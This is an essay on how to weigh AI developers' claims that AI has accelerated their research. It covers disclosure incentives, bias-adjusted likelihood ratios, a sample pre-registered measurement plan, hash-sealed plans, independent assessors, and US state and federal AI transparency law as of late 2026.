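Economists have worked out when people should treat silence as bad news. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines someone selling a box that holds up to 100 apples. The seller knows the number and can't lie about it, but may say nothing. If the seller says nothing, buyers should assume the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". By the same logic, they should take "at least six" to mean exactly six. Sellers therefore gain nothing by withholding the true number. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, similarly concludes that buyers expect whatever a salesman withholds to be unfavourable.

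This works only if buyers know that the seller has counted the apples and can easily check the answer. Grossman notes that anyone can weigh a diamond, but nobody can easily check a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor, because "best" is too vague. OpenAI's announcement of a research intern is closer to the doctor's claim, since the company didn't publish the test or the pass mark.

Disclosure must also cost very little. Suppose every number of apples is equally likely, buyers pay for the number they expect, and opening the box costs the seller the price of 40 apples. Only sellers with more than 80 apples would gain by opening it. Buyers who see a closed box should then expect about 40 apples, not far below the overall average of 50.

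Anthropic cited the risk of helping competitors as its reason for redacting parts of METR's November assessment. If that was the real reason, readers can infer little from the redactions about whether the hidden evidence was embarrassing. But if a developer won't release a figure that it is known to have and that competitors could hardly use, such as how many people contributed code each quarter, readers should trust its headline number less.

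Outsiders can infer very little when a developer publishes nothing about AI's effect on its research. The developer may not have measured the effect. Even if it has, outsiders don't know whether it would rather hide a large speed-up or a small one, so they can't tell which result its silence suggests.

### Admissions and boasts

People often give extra weight to statements that go against the speaker's interest, and Ioannidis's model shows why. If a developer wants to look fast, its bias turns disappointing results into impressive ones but not the reverse, so readers don't need to discount a disappointing report for bias. With *u* at 0.5, the developer would publish a disappointing result 10% of the time if AI had doubled its pace and 47.5% of the time if it hadn't. The ratio of those two rates, 0.21, is the same as for an unbiased study.

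This only works if readers know what the developer wants. Ioannidis describes a "reverse bias", in which conflicts of interest lead people to bury a real finding, and says it is probably less common than the usual kind. It may be more common among AI developers, who can have reasons both to exaggerate a speedup and to hide one. The table shows a reader's belief that AI has doubled a developer's pace, starting from 50% and with *u* set to 0.5 in whichever direction suits the developer.

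| What the developer wants | Belief after it reports a doubling | Belief after it reports no doubling |
|---|---|---|
| To look fast | 63% | 17% |
| To look slow | 94% | 38% |
| Readers can't tell, and both are equally likely | 70% | 33% |

An outsider who misjudges the developer's interest can end up far too confident in its report. Someone who thinks a company is reluctantly admitting to a doubling would be 94% sure of it, but the same report would justify only 63% confidence if the company were seeking investors.

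### Ranking the evidence

A report deserves more weight if the developer had little chance to shape it. The values of *u* below are guesses, and their order matters more than the exact numbers.

| Type of evidence | Example | Assumed *u* | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff impressions | Anthropic's Slack polls | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Activity counts that the developer chose to publish | Anthropic's code output, OpenAI's agent-workdays | 0.5 | 1.7 |
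| The developer's own results on a fixed test | Anthropic's exercise in speeding up a small training program | 0.3 | 2.6 |
| Outside assessors' conclusions from evidence that readers can't see | METR's November assessment | 0.2 | 3.5 |
| Results that outsiders can rerun | Sakana's chip programs | Close to 0 | Up to 16 |

Staff impressions deserve the least weight because they can be wrong even when nobody is trying to mislead. A fixed test is better evidence because Anthropic sets the goal and the measure of success in advance, though the company can still decide when to stop.

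Results that outsiders can rerun deserve the most weight because a mistake or a biased choice is unlikely to survive several independent attempts. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in *Most Published Research Findings Are False—But a Little Replication Goes a Long Way*, show that replication makes a finding more likely to be true. They cite a survey of reported links between genes and common diseases. Of the 166 links studied at least three times, only six held up consistently. Sakana's claim failed within days when outsiders checked it.

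These ratios apply only to what the evidence directly measures. If Anthropic released everything needed to rerun its 52-fold exercise, outsiders could become almost certain of the result and still know little about the company's overall pace of research.

### Three claims

In a poll, Anthropic's technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview gave them a fourfold uplift on projects they would have been working on anyway. Limiting the question to those projects should have excluded some of the low-value extra work, but Anthropic still expected the true uplift to be somewhat lower.

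*Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* (2022) explains that Ioannidis's framework treats a claim as either true or false. Uplift can take many values, so readers can give each plausible value its own probability. *My picture of the present in AI*, written just before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, estimated that research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic was going about 1.6 times as fast with AI. Someone who found that credible might have started with the probabilities in the second column.

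| True uplift | Probability before the poll | Chance that staff would answer about 4 | Probability after the poll |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| 2.5 | 35% | 40% | 42% |
| 4 | 15% | 60% | 27% |

The average estimate rises from 2.2 to 2.6, so the poll should change this reader's mind a little, but not nearly enough to accept the staff's answer.

In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A doubling would have crossed the company's threshold, so it had some reason to prefer a lower figure. If the speed-up was below 2, Anthropic would almost certainly have said so (perhaps a 95% chance). If it was slightly above 2, the company might have had a 50% chance of saying the same thing, because nobody can measure research speed that precisely. The statement is therefore 1.9 times as likely if the speed-up was below 2, so a reader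 who had put the probability of that at 50% would raise it to 66%.

The apple seller example gives another way to read that sentence. A company that wanted to look slow and believed its speed-up was 1.2 would probably have said "well below 2", so the vaguer wording suggests a number close to 2. That guess would have matched Anthropic's private estimate, but it would have been weakly supported, because Anthropic's policy uses the number 2, which gave the company a reason to mention it whatever its estimate was.

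METR's November assessment makes several claims that deserve different weights. One is that Anthropic's models are improving much faster than before on well-specified tasks. METR might have had an 80% chance of concluding that progress had sped up by a factor of about 2 if the true factor is at least 1.5, and a 20% chance if it is smaller. The second chance is that high because the result depends on how METR analyses the benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny, METR also acknowledged that the earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would make recent progress look fast by comparison. These guesses give a likelihood ratio of 4, enough to raise a reader's probability that the factor is at least 1.5 from 50% to 80%.

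METR's claim that AI caused most of the acceleration deserves a lower likelihood ratio, because Anthropic's own staff disagreed about it and readers can't see METR's reasons. If METR would have reached this conclusion 60% of the time when it was true and 30% when it was false, the ratio is 2, and a reader who started at 50% should end at 67%. News stories and newsletters that repeat METR's figures shouldn't raise that estimate further, since they would have appeared whether or not METR was right.

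## What would developers have to publish to make their claims checkable?

A developer's report is weak evidence largely because the developer can choose what to measure, and how, after seeing the results. It could give up most of that freedom by first publishing a list of the measures it tracks and a dated plan for testing the claim. It would then report every result the plan calls for, including disappointing ones, and let an outsider compare the figures with its internal records. Four proposals from 2026 cover most of the raw data such a plan would need, but they contain little about committing to an analysis beforehand.

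### What the existing proposals ask for

Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures and rate each for how easy it would be to collect and how sensitive it is. The most useful one for checking a speed-up is probably how researchers spend their time. Software would sort what is on a researcher's screen into activities such as writing code, designing experiments, instructing AI and reviewing its work. Kwa had to guess how much time Anthropic's researchers spent coding before agents arrived. It is too late to log that now, but a company that starts logging today would give later estimates a measured baseline. The software would miss any thinking done away from the screen, and staff may object to the tracking.

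Chan and colleagues also want developers to report how much less computing power they need each year to reach the same test score. If a score that took 100 units last year takes 25 this year, efficiency has risen fourfold. This measure tracks research progress more closely than an overall capability score does, because a capability score also rises when a company trains a bigger model. But it doesn't show whether people or AI found the better methods, and some methods only help in large training runs.

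*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) is a guide for developers reporting on models they use in-house. It suggests comparing the computing power used for AI-designed experiments with that used for human-designed ones, and comparing spending on AI for research with researchers' salaries. For staff surveys, it suggests checking how long people took on each question to spot careless answers. It also recommends that each report include the strongest arguments against its own conclusion. Under that rule, Anthropic's public August report would presumably have had to mention that a speed-up above 2 was plausible.

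*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026), a workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, lists 15 questions about capabilities, usage, safeguards and governance. They include how long AI agents work without human steering and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. Developers would answer every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change. The paper gives priority to four questions because answering them would put little burden on companies, but none of the four is about how fast research is going.

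*How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a report from the think tank Institute for Progress, calls for the most public information. It asks each company to publish how quickly its models are improving and how much of the improvement comes from each source, such as better data or more computing power.

| Proposal | Suited to publication | Better kept for regulators or trusted outsiders |
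|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | Test results and staff surveys; sensitive figures as industry-wide totals | AI's role in major decisions, AI attempts to subvert research, how computing power is divided, computing's share of research spending |
| Delaney and colleagues | A summary, with trade secrets and dangerous details removed | The full report, plus a separate annex on threats from insiders |
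| Charnock and colleagues | A high-level summary of what internal models do and how the company controls them | Exact computing figures, details of training processes, specific safeguards |
| Fist and colleagues | Nearly everything, including each company's use of AI in research | Breakthroughs that foreign rivals don't know about |

The sharpest disagreement is over computing power. Chan and colleagues rate how a company divides it among activities as highly sensitive, while Fist and colleagues would have companies publish this information because they think the public interest outweighs the commercial cost. Ratios are enough to check a speed-up, so a company could disclose that the computing power for its experiments had doubled without saying how many chips it owns.

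More data alone wouldn't stop a developer from choosing a flattering analysis, and would give it more figures to choose from.

### A sample plan for "AI has doubled our pace of progress"

The plan below is for an invented developer that files it on 1 January 2027.

| Item | What the plan fixes | What the developer can no longer do |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Overall AI progress is at least twice as fast as it would be without AI help | Switch to code output or researcher uplift |
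| Main measure | Points gained per year on a named capability index, with fixed tests and difficulty settings | Rescale the index after seeing the scores |
| Baseline period | The company's own pace in 2023 and 2024 | Move to a period that gives a better ratio |
| Period tested | All of 2027 | Stop after a good month |
| Models included | Every model that at least 100 research staff can use, released or not, dated from when they got access | Leave models out, or shift their dates |
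| Cause | A formula for the pace without AI, plus a randomised comparison of research projects | Pick the formula that gives AI the desired share |
| Other analyses | Two alternative versions of the formula, and public models only; all published | Report only the convenient ones |
| Decision rule | "Doubled" if the whole 95% range is above 2, "not doubled" if it is all below 2, otherwise "unresolved" | Describe 1.97 as "less than 2" and stop there |
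| Reporting date | 1 March 2028, whatever the result | Wait for better news or say nothing |
| Log of changes | The date and reason for each change, and which results staff had already seen | Change the plan quietly |

The hardest part is showing that AI caused the speedup. The formula estimates how fast the company would have moved without AI, given its chips and staff. Used alone, it would count any lucky discovery as an effect of AI, so the plan adds an experiment. The company takes 40 research projects of about two weeks each and randomly chooses half to have access to the newest models. The other half must use models from before 2026, because many staff would refuse to work without any AI. If the two groups progress equally fast, the company can't attribute its faster pace to its newest models. Forty projects would be enough to detect only a large difference.

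Suppose the developer gained 15 points a year in the baseline period and gains 36 in 2027, which is 2.4 times as fast. Its staff and training runs have grown at their old rates, but it has twice as many chips for experiments as it would have had on the old trend. The plan uses Redwood Research's assumptions that the speed of research on methods scales with computing power to the power of 0.45, and that two-thirds of progress comes from better methods. Without AI, research on methods would have been 1.37 times as fast as in the baseline period (2^0.45), and overall progress 1.24 times as fast. The research speed-up from AI is therefore 2.4 ÷ 1.24, or 1.93.

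| Exponent for computing power | Pace without AI, compared with the baseline | Research speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.15 | 2.08 |
| 0.45 (the plan's main analysis) | 1.24 | 1.93 |
| 0.7 | 1.42 | 1.69 |

Without a plan, a company seeking investors could use the first row to announce that AI had doubled its pace, and a company that wanted to stay below a safety threshold could use the last row to report that it was well short, both without publishing a false number. With the plan, the company has to report 1.93 as its main result and show the other two beside it.

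A plan set in advance would also have helped with METR's assessment of Anthropic, where estimates of the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on assumptions about task difficulty. It could have shown that nobody chose the main assumption for the result it gave, though not which assumption was right.

The verdict would often be "unresolved." If the range were proportionally as wide as METR's for Anthropic's acceleration (1.5 to 2.8 around an estimate of 1.9), the main estimate would have to be above about 2.5 to count as a doubling, or below about 1.4 to rule one out. So the developer should also commit to what it will do if the result is unresolved. For a safety threshold that triggers only extra monitoring and reporting, the sensible default is to act as if AI had doubled the pace.

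### Sealed plans

A developer may object that the plan would reveal secrets. The choice of tests could show rivals what the developer is trying to improve, and the number of models it expects to count could show how many it is training.

A developer could instead give the full plan to an auditor or regulator and publish only a hash, a short fingerprint that a standard program calculates from a file. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any length into 64 characters. Changing a single comma gives a completely different hash, and there is no publicly known practical way to recover the file from its hash or to write a second file with the same hash. When the developer later publishes the plan, anyone can recalculate the hash. If it matches the one published a year earlier, the plan hasn't been changed.

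A rival could guess at a short plan and test each guess against the hash, so the company should add a long string of random characters to the file before hashing it. It should also leave a full copy with the auditor. Letting the whole system depend on one algorithm would be unwise. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the US National Security Agency urged "immediate" action to upgrade cryptographic standards in early December 2026, after disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic.

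Hashes also leave a loophole, because a company could write ten plans, publish ten hashes and later open only the one that gave the answer it wanted. An auditor that holds the plans can prevent this by accepting only one per claim and publishing how many it holds. The company should also commit to a date for opening the plan, or it could keep an awkward one sealed forever. Charnock and colleagues suggest a similar delay for details of how internal models relate to released ones. Auditors and regulators would see these details first, and the public a little later.

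Neither a hash nor a trusted holder can show that the results are true, because a company could follow its plan exactly and enter false scores. They also can't fix a poor measure. Researchers can register a drug trial before the first patient enrols, but an AI developer sees new test scores all the time and may already know roughly what its plan will show when it writes the plan. Limiting the plan to models that the company has not yet begun to train would help, but the pace without AI would still be an estimate.

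### Who should do the checking

An assessor first needs a complete list of the company's relevant internal measures, which METR lacked at Anthropic. The assessor should also be able to rerun some of the tests instead of relying on the company's scores. The company could still remove trade secrets from the published report, but the report would have to include the result of the registered analysis and a statement of whether the removed material would change the conclusion. A multi-year contract would make it harder for a company to punish a critical report by refusing access next time.

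Paying evaluators without compromising their independence is more difficult. Anthropic's draft federal bill would let companies pay their own evaluators if the payment "is not contingent on the evaluations' results", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). That rules out payment tied to a favorable result, but a company that chooses its evaluator can still hire a more lenient one next year. New York's RAISE Act, a state law on advanced AI, offers a better model. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that large developers must share the cost of the state office that administers the law. Developers could fund assessors the same way, with the regulator deciding who assesses whom.

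The government could also do the work itself. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on one proposed framework, notes that with only about five leading developers, government assessments could be faster and more independent than those from a private industry built from scratch. But their quality would depend on how well the agency responsible, the Department of Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is staffed. Fist and colleagues want Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year and let it station staff inside AI companies.

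In a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman, who runs an organisation called Fathom, argues that the technology changes too quickly for fixed rules and says he prefers "a competitive market of independent verifiers". Rapid change is a good reason to keep the methods flexible, but verifiers who compete for developers' business have a reason to be lenient. With so few companies to assess, having a regulator assign verifiers seems safer than competition.

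Developers have accepted a shared assessor before. Charnock and colleagues mention a joint risk assessment in which METR examined the strongest in-house models of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. If all four filed plans with the same main measure, outsiders could compare the companies as well as check each one.

### What the law requires in December 2026

Neither California's nor New York's law requires companies to disclose anything specific to automated AI research, according to Fist and colleagues. Both laws cover the risks of using advanced models internally, which overlaps with automated research but leaves large gaps.

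The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies most of its duties to developers that train very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and, normally every three months, send the state a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use of their models. Developers submit the summaries through a confidential portal, described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, and the public can't obtain them through records requests.

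New York's governor signed the final RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act sets nearly the same quarterly duty and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (New York State Senate, 2026). An early version of the bill would have required large developers to hire outside auditors, but lawmakers removed that requirement.

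Both laws define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to a single incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A company whose research had doubled in speed could conclude that this created no such risk and leave the speed-up out of its summaries.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer. According to Delaney and colleagues, companies that sign it must assess their models' ability to automate AI research as a possible source of risk, and must tell the EU's AI Office how they use each model, including to develop other models. The second requirement would reveal how widely a company uses AI in research, but not necessarily how much AI speeds that research up.

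| Rule | What it requires on internal use | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Public framework; confidential summaries of risk assessments, normally quarterly | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | Nearly the same, with larger fines for repeat violations | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU code of practice | Reports to the AI Office on how each model is used, including in AI development | Applies to companies that signed |
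| AI Incident Reporting Act | Reports on internal models that show they can substantially speed up AI research | Introduced in June 2026, not law |
| FRONTIER Act | As introduced: public framework, confidential risk summaries, incident reports within 72 hours | Introduced in July 2026 and since revised, not law |
| MONITOR Act | Mainly concerns release: the government must approve an advanced model first | Introduced, not law |
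| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside AI companies | Discussion draft |

The FRONTIER Act would also require independent audits of large developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act published an outline on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026) and a discussion draft about two weeks later. The SAFE AI Act's evaluators would be best placed to hold sealed plans, since they could see the results as they came in.

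The White House may act before Congress. Hashim and colleagues report that its AI task force has given leading developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors. These auditors wouldn't necessarily check claims about research speed, but they could hold a sealed plan with little extra work.

The two state laws could also make a plan binding without new legislation. Both require a developer to follow its own published framework and, if it makes a significant change, to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company that put its plan for measuring research speed in that framework would therefore be legally required to follow the plan and explain any significant change. Both laws also require a company that removes trade secrets from a published document to keep the full text for five years, so investigators could later compare the two versions. New York's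 new office could go further, because the law lets it consider additional reporting requirements.

These routes have limits. A company can avoid the duty by keeping its plan out of the framework. Even New York's larger fines are tiny next to Anthropic's revenue, and a rule may achieve little when regulators rarely impose fines, as medicine's results-posting law shows. A December 2025 executive order also directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome, according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The three main federal bills, by contrast, would leave stronger state laws in place.

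Advocates disagree about how much should be compulsory. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organisations told Senate leaders that audits must be mandatory and independent, and that models need more examination before both internal use and public release (ARI, 2026). Fist and colleagues support legally requiring developers to report on risk management and incidents, but would leave the reporting of figures on research automation voluntary.

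If publishing figures is voluntary, companies can still report selectively. A narrower duty might satisfy both camps. No company would have to publish a speed-up, but any company that did, or that said it was below a threshold, would first have to file a plan. This resembles the medical editors' rule, which applied only to researchers who wanted to publish in their journals. Assessors could impose this duty without waiting for a law by refusing to endorse any claim that had no dated plan.

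### Cost, gaming and measures that go out of date

Charnock and colleagues expect most of the cost of regular reporting to come from setting it up, though they didn't estimate the total. The sample plan mostly uses scores and records that a large developer probably keeps anyway. Its experiment would take more staff time. If 20 two-week projects each took twice as long with older models, the company would lose about 40 weeks of one researcher's time. A company with hundreds of researchers could spare that time, but a small developer might reasonably skip the experiment.

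A more serious problem is that companies can game a number once it matters, for example by training models on tests similar to those in the index. Chan and colleagues warn that companies might also understate automation for fear of government intervention, and suggest paying outside organisations to collect the data in a standard way. An assessor could also keep some test questions secret and check a random sample of records.

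Charnock and colleagues think developers have little incentive to mislead, because regulators can use their written reports against them. That seems too optimistic for claims about research speed, where a company can give a false impression just by leaving out how uncertain it is. They warn, more convincingly, that publishing a sudden shift of computing power into internal research could push rivals to make the same shift, which is a good reason to report such shifts confidentially first.

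The available measures may also be too immature to standardise. Most of the measures that Chan and colleagues propose show automation only after it has happened. Progress could also depend on one task that only people can do, such as choosing a research direction. Automating almost everything else might then have little effect on the pace of research, and automating that last task could speed it up dramatically while barely changing the measures.

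This is a strong argument against writing particular measures into law, but a weaker one against requiring a dated plan, because a company can choose new measures each year. The plan can also name replacement tests in advance. For example, if the best model scores above 95% on one test, the company would switch to the next test on the list and run its older models on it too.

A yearly report could still arrive too late, given how quickly OpenAI's use of agents grew in mid-2026. A developer could give its assessor interim results every quarter, on the same schedule as its filings in California. The plan would allow the developer to announce a doubling only in the final report, so that it couldn't do so after one lucky quarter. But the developer would have to tighten its safeguards as soon as an interim result reached 2.
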